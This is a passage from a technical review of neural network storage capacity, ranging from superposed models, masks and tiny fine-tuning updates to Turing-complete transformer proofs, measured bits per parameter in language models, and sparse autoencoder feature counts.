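The scores can also hold enough information to specify the matching. There are 1,000,000! ways to match a million first names with a million last names, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A million different scores need about 20 bits each, so the two million scores hold about 40 million bits. The network's capacity to store the matching depends on the number and precision of its weights rather than on the number of neurons.

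This makes the design less robust. If all scores must lie between −1 and 1, a million of them are about 0.000002 apart, and a tiny error in one weight can make the network accept the wrong pair. The design also gives only a yes-or-no answer. Both neurons are off for every famous person, so a later layer can't use them to identify the person.

Training can find this trick, though not always easily. Two neurons with a slightly modified ReLU learned it reliably when their weights started out negative. In a six-neuron network trained to recognise eight athletes, some neurons added up evidence for several athletes at once, much like shared channels, while others worked in pairs and cancelled scores.

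### Parameters per function

Counting parameters as well as neurons changes the picture considerably.

| Task | Functions | Neurons | Parameters | Parameters per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of each input, fourth-power error | 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two-input ANDs, one output | 8 | 16 | 288 | 36 |
| Four-input ANDs, three outputs | 24 | 32 | about 1,150 | 48 |
| Every pairwise AND, with readout | 4,950 | 1,000 | 10.1 million | about 2,000 |
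| Recognising 1,000 name pairs | 1,000 | 2 | about 4,000 | 4 |

The last row overstates the count, because the 1,000 pairs together make up one yes-or-no function. Even with that count, every network in the table has at least four parameters for each thing it computes or stores.

None of these experiments tried to find the smallest number of weights needed. Such an experiment would train a network on many independently chosen functions, each with its own output, and reduce the number or precision of the weights until training failed. Adler and colleagues come closest with their random ANDs, but their networks made errors before the ANDs outnumbered the neurons. In the two tasks where functions clearly outnumber neurons, the set of functions is fixed, so the weights don't have to encode which functions were chosen.

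The networks are also small and shallow. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did try computing 1,000 ReLUs with 500 neurons and 500,000 trainable weights. The error was again spread evenly, but they did not check whether the network used the same code. All of these networks have a single hidden layer, so they are not subject to the propagation error that limits how many small circuits fit into a large network.

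## Storing many tasks in one set of weights, selected by a key or a prompt

In the small trained networks, the weights and the input fully determined the network's behavior. Other systems also receive a selector that picks the task, such as a key, a mask, a few extra numbers or a written instruction. One set of weights can then seem to hold thousands of algorithms or even, in theory, every algorithm. Whether it does depends on how much of each algorithm is in the weights rather than in the selector.

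### Adding models together under different keys

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored several networks of the same shape in the space of one. In the simplest version, each network has a key made of random plus and minus signs, one for each input of a layer. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two models, and C₁ and C₂ are diagonal matrices containing their keys, the stored matrix is

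W = W₁C₁ + W₂C₂.

Flipping a sign twice restores it, so multiplying by the first key again gives

WC₁ = W₁ + W₂C₂C₁.

The first term is the model we want. The second is the other model with its signs randomly scrambled, and it causes the noise.

Suppose a neuron has four inputs. Its weights are (2, 1, 1, 2) in the first model and (1, 2, 2, 1) in the second, and the keys are (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, +, −). The stored weights are (3, −1, 1, −3). Multiplying them by the first key gives (3, −1, −1, 3), where the middle two weights have the wrong sign. But if all four inputs are 1, the neuron's sum is 4, fairly close to the correct value of 6. Adding the two models without keys would give 12.

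The scrambled terms cancel more fully when there are more inputs. With K models and M inputs, the squared noise is about (K − 1)/M of the squared signal. This assumes the terms of the wanted sum mostly reinforce one another. If their signs were random too, a single other model would add as much noise as there is signal, so the method can't recover arbitrary matrices applied to arbitrary inputs. Cheung and colleagues rely on data such as images occupying only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

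A test of the method used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each new task rearranged the 784 pixels of every image in a new random order, and the network learned 50 such tasks one after another. Accuracy on the last ten tasks averaged 97.6% with sign keys, against 61.8% for an ordinary network. The most recently learned tasks are the easiest to remember, but accuracy on the first task also hardly fell in a network with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer.

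Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) extended this to 250 tasks in *Supermasks in Superposition*, using random rotations as keys. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, accuracy fell from 97.2% with ten tasks to 61.1% with 250. In one with layers of 300 and 100 neurons, it fell from 94.8% to 36.7%. The noise formula fits this pattern. For 1,024 inputs, it gives squared noise of about 1% of the signal with ten models and 24% with 250. The larger network's accuracy fell even though it still had more than 7,000 weights per task with 250 tasks.

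The keys contain hardly any information. In one version, the key for task k is the kth power of a single random key, so the task's number is enough to reconstruct it. This version still reached 97.2% on the last ten of the 50 tasks. Everything specific to a task must therefore be in the shared weights, and the bit limit applies to them in full.

A direct successor, *RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), stores only the differences between related models. It started with versions of one image model, CLIP, each trained further on a different task. It subtracted the original weights from each version, scrambled the differences with random sign flips and a reshuffling of layers, and added them up. With 20 tasks, the recovered models averaged 93.5% accuracy, against 94.2% for the separate models, and needed about a ninth of the storage. Adding up the differences without scrambling gave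 73.8%.

Adding models does not increase the storage, because a random seed can regenerate each key. Accuracy falls slightly, from 99.9% of the separate models' accuracy with eight tasks to 99.3% with 20. The loss in *RanDeS* is probably this small because the models differ from a shared model only by small corrections, which take far fewer bits to specify than 20 unrelated networks.

*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a version without keys. It adds up small corrections for the same task, each trained for a different base model, and gives every base model the whole sum. Only a base model's own weights can then separate its correction from the others.

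### Masks over random weights

Supermasks store what is learned in a mask rather than in the weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) introduced the idea of freezing a network's weights at random values and training only a mask, which keeps some connections and deletes the rest. Wortsman and colleagues trained one mask per task over the same random weights. In each layer of their network, every weight is either c or −c, so a mask can't adjust a weight's size.

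On the rearranged digits, a network with layers of 300 and 100 neurons learned 2,500 tasks with about 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for separately trained networks. Learning a new task can't reduce accuracy on an old one, because the old task's mask never changes.

The system also selected which of the 2,500 masks to use from a single image, so the user didn't have to name the task. It first applied the average of all the masks, then calculated which mask would make the output most confident if given slightly more influence, and switched to that one. The system still had to store every mask.

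This network has 315,200 weights and 500 outputs, most of which are spares that help it identify the task. A mask has one bit per weight, so the 2,500 masks contain 788 million bits, as many as 78 trained networks of the same shape with 32-bit weights. The random weights can be regenerated from a seed, so only the seed has to be stored. Nearly all of the information is therefore in the masks, and it would be misleading to say that 315,200 weights store 2,500 tasks.

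Masks are still an efficient way to store tasks. In a test with 100 image-classification tasks, each with ten categories, the smallest set of masks took up 65.5 megabytes, less than the 102 megabytes of a single ordinary network of the same shape. The masks reached 86.4% accuracy, while one hundred separate networks reached 92.6% but took up about 10,200 megabytes. The masks were small because they kept few connections, which can be listed using about 0.2 bits per weight for each task.

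Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a second network of fixed size, which could settle into any one of them. The bit limit applies to this network too, so it can't hold an ever-growing list of arbitrary masks. They tested it on only five tasks.

### Changing a large model with thirteen numbers

In recent work on language models, the part that selects the behaviour has become tiny. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, changed every adapted weight matrix W of a trained model to

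W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers raised the score of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The size of this gain is doubtful, because a table in the same paper lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six sets of problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

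At 16 bits each, 13 numbers contain 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text, which seems too little to hold a method for solving mathematical problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and learns mainly a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Their other results fit this explanation. Such small updates helped large models much more than small ones, and they worked well only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the model to imitate worked solutions gave 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, perhaps because the model must then also learn irrelevant details of the solutions. All the tests were mathematical, and the Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems before.

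There are 2²⁰⁸ possible updates of this size, but the model does not contain 2²⁰⁸ independent mechanisms. The base weights and the random matrices fix what each update does, so nobody can choose it. Most updates are probably useless.

The random matrices also affect the count. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) points out in a follow-up that different seeds give unrelated sets of possible updates, so the trained numbers don't specify an update without the seed. Choosing the best of 1,024 seeds adds ten bits to the update's description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the shortness of such updates to limit how much worse the model can do on new problems than on its training data, since an update with few possible values can't memorise much of that data.

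### A prompt that contains the program

A prompt can also supply the algorithm itself. Qiu and colleagues proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, so it can't simply list the answers.

The proof constructs the transformer. Its prompts are programs for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The transformer writes down each instruction as it executes it, and uses this record to determine what is on the tapes. The programs, inputs and intermediate steps need only 23 distinct tokens (the symbols a transformer reads and writes). The programs can also be short. For example, an ordinary two-tape Turing machine with ten working states becomes a program of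 271 instructions.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The transformer looks up earlier tokens by attending only to the best match, whereas real transformers take a weighted average over many tokens.
- A computation of t steps may need working whose length grows as t log t.
- Arithmetic inside the transformer is exact, or at least has a precision that grows as log(n + t) bits for an input of length n.

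The precision has to grow because the best match can be only slightly better than the second best. In a text of I tokens, the difference may be as small as about 1/I⁵. Ignoring constant factors, the transformer needs about 50 bits of precision for 1,000 tokens and 100 bits for a million. Fixed precision therefore limits how long this transformer can run, even though its number of weights never changes.

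In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) removed the need for growing precision. Their transformer treats its window of visible text as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. With a fixed number of bits in its weights, it can run any program in its prompt if the window grows in proportion to the memory the program needs. As the window grows, a formula must also adjust how the transformer encodes distances between tokens.

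Both constructions use best-match attention, but *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the weighted average that real models use. In the construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), only the attention weights need increasing precision, and the number of bits grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

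Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer of a common type can't even do arithmetic on expressions of every length if its precision is fixed and nothing else may grow. Its encoding of positions eventually repeats, and very small attention weights round to zero. The same kind of transformer becomes universal again when it runs in a loop with simple tools and an external memory.

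A language model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many different prompts, so "unboundedly many algorithms" describes an idealised machine. The positive theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training produces such an interpreter.

### Adding the selector's bits to the weights

One rule covers all these systems: add the bits of the keys, masks or prompts to the bits of the weights. If all the selectors together contain E bits, the earlier limit becomes

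Tk ≤ Nb + E,

where T is again the number of independently chosen mechanisms and k the number of bits each one takes.

Suppose an interpreter has 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, and a user keeps a library of 50,000 prompts. Each prompt has 200 tokens from an alphabet of 23, so it contains up to 905 bits. The weights contain 80,000 bits and the library about 45 million, or 99.8% of the total. The system has five times as many programs as weights, but the weights alone could specify at most 88 programs of this length.

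We measure a selector's size by the length of its shortest description, so a random key is only as large as the seed or number that specifies it. The table applies this measure to the systems above.

| System | Tasks | Bits in the shared weights | Bits in the selector, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, 2,048 neurons per layer | 50 | 186 million | about 6 |
| Masks on rearranged digits | 2,500 | a random seed | 315,200 |
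| Thirteen trained numbers | 1 | 122 billion | 208, plus a seed |
| Prompts in the example | 50,000 | 80,000 | up to 905 |

The figures assume 32-bit weights for the network with keys and 16-bit weights for the language model.

A system can also find an algorithm that nobody gave it. Li and Wang note that a transformer could run a universal search, which tries programs until one solves the problem in the prompt. The rule still holds, because the problem and the search procedure together determine which program the search finds. The system uses computing time to find the program instead of storing it.

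### One general mechanism or many specific ones

The number of bits in the selector also helps a researcher decide what to count as a mechanism in the weights. If a short selector produces complicated behaviour, most of that behaviour must come from the weights. The 208-bit update is an example, so it makes sense to look for the mathematical methods in the base model. If the prompt spells out an unfamiliar procedure in full and the model follows it, the weights may contribute only a general ability to follow instructions, and it would be a mistake to count every such procedure as a separate mechanism in the weights.

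A researcher can test whether a model interprets the procedure in its prompt or only recognises a familiar task by changing one step of the procedure. An interpreter's output should change accordingly, but the output of a model that has only recognised the task may stay the same. If damaging one part of the network makes many unrelated procedures fail together, they probably share a general mechanism.

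The rearranged digits are a harder case. The shortest description of the 2,500 tasks is probably one digit recogniser and 2,500 pixel orders. Each order takes about 6,400 bits, so if the recogniser is a network with 32-bit weights, the total is about 26 million bits, a thirtieth of what the masks contain. But each mask may instead select its own recogniser, in which case the network has 2,500 mechanisms for what is, apart from the pixel order, one task.

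Comparing the masks could show how much they share. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from medical images that masks trained on the same frozen network overlap more when their tasks are more alike. Wortsman and colleagues found similar evidence on 20 tasks made from one collection of photographs, where starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, about the same as that of separately trained networks. When masks overlap like this, it seems best to count the shared connections once and add only what each task changes. But overlap alone doesn't prove that tasks share a mechanism, because the same connection can serve different purposes in different tasks.

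## Storing facts: what theory allows and what language models reach

It is hard to count the mechanisms a network holds when its tasks share weights, but facts are easier to count. A researcher can generate facts at random, so that none follows from the others, and know exactly how many bits each one takes. Theorists have worked out how few weights are needed to store such facts, and experimenters have measured how many of them language models store.

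### Packing answers into the digits of a weight

Suppose a network must memorise Nₛ points, where each point is a list of numbers with an arbitrary label. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √Nₛ parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no two points are too close together. Their network is only 12 neurons wide but very deep, and it works in three stages:

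1. The first layers turn each point into a single number, scaled so that any two points end up at least 2 apart.
2. The designer has divided these numbers into groups of neighbours and prepared two long integers for each group. The integer u lists the rounded positions of the group's points, and w lists their labels in the same order. The next layers find the input's group and pass on its u and w.
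3. The remaining layers cut one position after another off u and compare each with the input. When a position matches, the network outputs the corresponding label from w.

In decimal digits, a group with points at 12, 37 and 58 and labels 1, 0 and 1 would have u = 123758 and w = 101. For the input 37, the network first cuts 12 from u, which doesn't match, and then 37, which does, so it outputs the second digit of w, which is 0.

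The real network does this in binary. It repeatedly applies a triangle-shaped function built from ReLUs, and each application exposes one more binary digit. The network needs more layers to find the right group when there are more groups, and more layers to search that group when groups are larger. The total is smallest when these two numbers of layers are about equal, which gives the square root.

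A million one-bit labels thus fit into about 1,000 weights of about 1,000 bits each, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each weight stores about 1,000 labels, but only about one per bit.

The ignored factors are large in practice, because the network has to store the positions as well as the labels. With a million points, each position takes at least 44 bits in this construction, so the positions take at least 44 million bits in total, compared with one million for the labels.

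### VC dimension and why the weights must be long

A network's VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way by changing its weights. Only one set of that size has to work. For example, the threshold neuron with two on/off inputs can label three of its four input patterns in all eight ways. It can label all four in only 14 of the 16 possible ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

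VC dimension can be far smaller than capacity in bits. A threshold neuron with 1,000 inputs has a capacity of about 991,000 bits but a VC dimension of only 1,001. It can compute an enormous number of different functions, but it cannot produce every possible combination of answers on any set of more than 1,001 input patterns.

For ReLU networks with N parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order N², however precise the weights are. A network that can memorise any set of a million separated points must be able to label at least one such set in every way, so it needs on the order of 1,000 parameters. Vardi and colleagues therefore come within a small logarithmic factor of the best possible result. (The network with d + 1 specially designed neurons and one enormous weight can do better because its neurons are not ReLUs.)

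Each weight also needs many bits, because a description of the network must contain at least as many bits as the million labels. Vardi and colleagues describe a network by listing each nonzero weight's value and the two neurons it connects. With 1,000 weights and at most 1,000 neurons, the connections take up at most 20 bits per weight, so each value needs about 980. More generally, a network that memorises Nₛ points with Nₛ/B parameters needs roughly B bits per parameter. Vardi and colleagues proved that roughly B bits are also enough for B up to √Nₛ, again ignoring logarithms.

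With 16-bit weights and fixed connections, a network needs at least 62,500 weights to store a million labels. A network that reached this limit would still store 16 times as many labels as it has weights.

The saving also requires depth, because the network reads only a few digits per layer. A network with L layers needs about Nₛ/L parameters, so one with ten layers would need about 100,000 for a million points. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes a similar construction for transformers that memorises sequences. Its number of parameters grows as the square root of the sequences' total length, but its number of layers must grow with the length of each sequence.

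All this shows only that suitable weights exist. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether training could find them.

### Answers that survive noisy inputs

A network that has memorised a point may give a different answer for an input very close to it. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how many parameters a network needs to give the right label everywhere within some distance of each point. They express this distance as a fraction ρ of the largest possible distance, which is half the distance between the two closest points with different labels.

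The table applies their formulas to a million points with 1,000 coordinates each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Noise tolerance ρ | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000006 or less | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.006 | 440,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63 billion | 250,000 |

If the noise is tiny, robustness requires no extra parameters. At ρ = 0.5, it requires at least a hundred times as many, and possibly vastly more, since the lower and upper bounds are still far apart.

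The packed design can't tolerate much noise because it first reduces each point to a single number. This can bring distant points very close together without shrinking noise in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues proved that for some sets of points, the first layer needs at least ρ² times as many neurons as the points have coordinates, which is 250 in the last row of the table.

Noise in the inputs is a different problem from limited precision in the weights. The bounds in the table allow any number of bits per weight, and the requirement for many bits applies even if every input is exact. A network can tolerate noisy inputs with coarse weights if it has enough weights, and it can fail at a very small disturbance even if its weights are very precise.

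In a transformer, attention layers collect information from earlier tokens and pass it to layers of ordinary neurons, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which store many of the model's facts. The attention layers never isolate the subject of a question perfectly, so the MLPs have to handle noisy inputs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, inserted fact-storing MLPs of different sizes into a small transformer. The transformer became reliable only when the right answer scored clearly higher than all the others, even though a smaller margin was enough for an MLP to answer every exact query correctly.

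### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much language models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Specifying these facts takes 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies expressed the facts in many different sentences. The models had between one million and half a billion parameters and were trained on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people.

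Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. For example, a birth city is one of 200, so it takes 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half is one bit short, so it has stored 6.6 bits. They added up these bits over all attributes and people, with a similar calculation for the names, to get the total. They proved that the weights must contain at least about this many bits, even if many of the model's answers are uncertain or wrong.

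After training on each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Even transformers without MLPs reached about 2 bits, so attention layers can store facts too. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about half of the people in the data after some training on questions about the other half.

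Language models reach two bits per parameter under good conditions. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the figure fell to 1 bit. It fell by another factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text was about other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two, apparently because the model learned which texts were worth remembering.

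### 3.6 bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704 bits.

A model that predicts a string well can be used to compress it. The number of bits the model has memorised is the string's original length minus its compressed length. Training on more strings raised the total until the model was full, after which the total stayed level. One model with 1.06 million parameters levelled off at 3.75 million bits, or about 5,300 complete strings. Across all model sizes, the average was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter.

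These models used 16-bit weights. Switching to 32-bit weights raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so doubling the memory for each weight increased the stored information by only 9%.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one found 2 bits and the other 3.6:

- **What counts.** Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also used weights to learn how the sentences were worded. In the random strings, every token counts.
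- **How the model recalls it.** A model has to find a person's birth city from the name, whatever the wording of the sentence. A random string always continues in the same way.
- **Length of training.** Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings each. In a set of 16,000 strings, each one appeared about 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies.

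Some direct evidence suggests that the counting method matters. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, applied both methods to a single low-precision model trained on biographies. Counting names and attributes gave 0.34 bits per parameter, and the compression method gave 0.56. The ratio between these figures is close to the ratio between 2 and 3.6, though one model is weak evidence.

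Other tasks give lower figures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers to give a random label to each short input and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, since training may miss better settings. But for a trained language model, about 1 to 4 is a better estimate of b than 16 or 32.

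### Storing facts in coarser weights

Although a 16-bit weight holds only 2 bits of knowledge, that knowledge is evidently spread over more digits than it strictly needs. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits and found almost no loss, but when they rounded to 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Training with coarse weights from the start works better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the biography experiment with models of up to about 50 million parameters. The table gives the bits stored per parameter in a model with about 27 million. A ternary weight has three possible values, so it can hold at most 1.58 bits.

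| Precision | Rounded after training, best method | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, improved schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. The standard schedule lowers it gradually throughout training, while the improved one keeps it high and lowers it only in the last tenth. Under the standard schedule, ternary models first stored facts and then seemed to lose most of them.

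This apparent loss came from a single attribute. The models never learned people's birth months, and the output weights for the twelve months kept growing until the models made wrong guesses with extreme confidence, which the calculation penalizes by subtracting bits. The models' other predictions hardly changed, so Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge was lost. When they made the month predictable from the first name, the problem disappeared, so the figure of 0.16 reflects a failure of training rather than the limit of ternary weights.

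Coarse weights also make better use of memory, up to a point. With the improved schedule, a 4-bit model stores about 0.31 bits of knowledge per bit of memory, and a 16-bit model only about 0.10. So for a fixed amount of memory, more weights with fewer bits each work better. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from models' overall prediction error, even at very low precision. In the biography experiment, however, the knowledge stored per bit of memory drops again below 3 bits per weight, to roughly 0.22 bits for ternary models.

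A language model can lose knowledge without losing much fluency. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small language models with heavily rounded weights still write rare words they can no longer define.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. We could therefore count either all of their parameters or only those used for a given token.

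Total parameter count is a better measure of a model's capacity to store facts than the number of parameters it uses on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which use 8.8% of their parameters on any one token. These models stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, and ordinary models stored 1.3 times as much. Counting only the parameters used on each token would give about 17 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold.

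The same seems to be true of much larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure details. Scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Among mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of active parameters explained 41%. This suggests that experts which are idle on most inputs still hold facts. The test doesn't measure stored knowledge in bits, and it can estimate a model's size only to within a factor of about three.

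### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters stores 2 billion bits. If a fact takes 50 bits, the model stores 40 million facts, or one for every 25 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would store 72 million.

But 50 bits is a lot for one fact, slightly more than all six attributes of an invented person take together. The count is higher if each fact takes fewer bits.

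| What counts as one fact | Bits | Number in a billion parameters | Parameters per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six attributes of a person | 47.6 | 42 million | 24 |
| A birth date | 16.0 | 125 million | 8 |
| A birth city | 7.6 | 262 million | 3.8 |
| A gender | 1 | 2 billion | 0.5 |

The table assumes that the list of people is already known and that 2 bits per parameter applies to each type of fact. Only the one-bit facts outnumber the parameters. The limit is the same as for any independently chosen operations, but it uses the measured 2 bits per parameter instead of the nominal precision of a weight.

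### Many facts, one lookup

Nobody would say that a phone book with 40 million entries contains 40 million methods for finding a number. A network can store facts in much the same way. Suppose that each question corresponds to a direction kᵢ, called a key, and each answer to a direction vᵢ, called a value. A designer can store all the pairs in one matrix,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ plus a little of every other value, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with k₁. If the keys are nearly at right angles, v₁ is the largest part of the result. The same operation retrieves every other fact when W is multiplied by that fact's key.

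This formula resembles W = Σₜ EₜwₜUₜ, which combined many small circuits in one large network. But each circuit had its own weights wₜ, and a stored fact has nothing similar. It consists of an address and an answer, and replacing "Princeton" with "Boston" changes the answer but not the steps that lead to it.

The capacity of such a matrix is known precisely. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves that a d × d matrix can match n random keys with their values as long as 2n ln n is less than d². *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) finds the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. If d = 1,000, the matrix has a million weights and can store up to about 46,500 facts. Specifying one of 46,500 answers takes about 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.7 bits per weight.

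An MLP can do the same with a nonlinear step that separates the keys better. Garcia and colleagues designed MLPs with N parameters that store a number of facts proportional to N/log N. This is the fastest possible growth if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, because each fact takes more bits to store when there are more possible answers. They also replaced the MLP in a small trained transformer with one that stored different facts, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The transformer then gave the new answers almost perfectly, so in this case at least, the facts were data for a shared procedure.

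Large language models probably don't store their facts in such a simple table. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, so looking up a fact may involve many layers. A model may have several lookup procedures for different types of facts, but there is no reason to expect a separate one for each fact.

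The bit limit applies to facts in the same way as to operations in the strict sense, so the measurements are good evidence of how many independent choices training can store. They are much weaker evidence of how many different calculations a model can learn. A circuit with its own 10 × 10 weights at 8 bits each would take 800 bits per layer, as much as 16 facts of 50 bits each. None of these experiments tested whether training can store such circuits as densely as it stores facts such as birthdays.

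### When an algorithm replaces the facts

An algorithm can also take far fewer bits to store than the answers it produces. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A clock with 113 hours gives 12,656 division problems, and the training data included the answers to half of them. Storing those answers as unrelated facts would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at the 0.8 bits per parameter Song and Ye had measured for random labels.

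Slightly smaller models still solved nearly all the problems, including those they had never seen, so they must have found regularities that take less space than the table. Such a model would contain 12,656 items if we counted facts, but it may contain only one algorithm.

Some models large enough to memorise the table learned the general rule without memorising the table first, because they learned the rule faster than they could have memorised the same amount of random data. Only still larger models memorised the training answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern known as grokking.

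Li found signs of the same difference between facts and skills in full-sized language models. Newer models often match the reasoning of older ones many times their size. If they had improved as quickly at storing facts, their scores on his factual questions should have risen by about 0.013 per month at a given size. Across 100 models, the measured rise was 0.001 per month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Better training can apparently fit a skill into fewer weights, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store an obscure founding date.

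## How many components are found in trained language models

Researchers count a trained model's mechanisms, rather than its stored bits, by decomposing the model into components and examining what each one does. Their totals range from a few thousand to tens of millions, and much of the difference comes from settings the researchers choose. Methods that decompose activations tend to find more components when they are allowed more. One method that decomposes weights found about the same number even when allowed eight times as many.

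### Dictionaries of directions

To learn its dictionary of directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activations x into a long list of numbers f, then tries to reconstruct x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Bf + b.

The entries of f are the SAE's latents. Each latent has one direction, a column of B, and its value sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. Training brings x̂ close to x, while a penalty keeps most latents at zero on any one input. If this works well, each latent responds to one recognisable feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although they trained the SAE only on text.

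A transcoder has the same form, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

In both methods, the researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million for a single layer, and in the same year OpenAI researchers used 16 million for a layer of GPT-4. More recent collections usually have smaller dictionaries but cover more layers and models. They include McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and the SAEs in He, Wang and colleagues' *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

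| Source | Model | Latents in one dictionary | What one dictionary covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 or 34 million | one layer |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million | the MLPs of all layers |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 to 1 million | one part of a layer, or several layers |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models | 32,000 to 128,000 | one layer |
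| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 or 65,000 | one part of a layer |

The choice of dictionary size depends largely on computing power. In trial runs, Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents grew with the computing budget, roughly as a power law. Many of the latents in their larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. These dead latents don't show that the model was running out of features, because the OpenAI researchers had few dead latents in a dictionary of 16 million after changing the training method.

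Adding up the latents in dictionaries from different layers overcounts distinct features, because a feature that persists through many layers is counted many times. For example, the SAEs that He and colleagues trained at three places in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B have 65,536 latents each, or 5.5 million in total. When McDougall and colleagues combined latents from different layers to initialise larger dictionaries, many represented nearly the same concept, and they had to filter out the duplicates.

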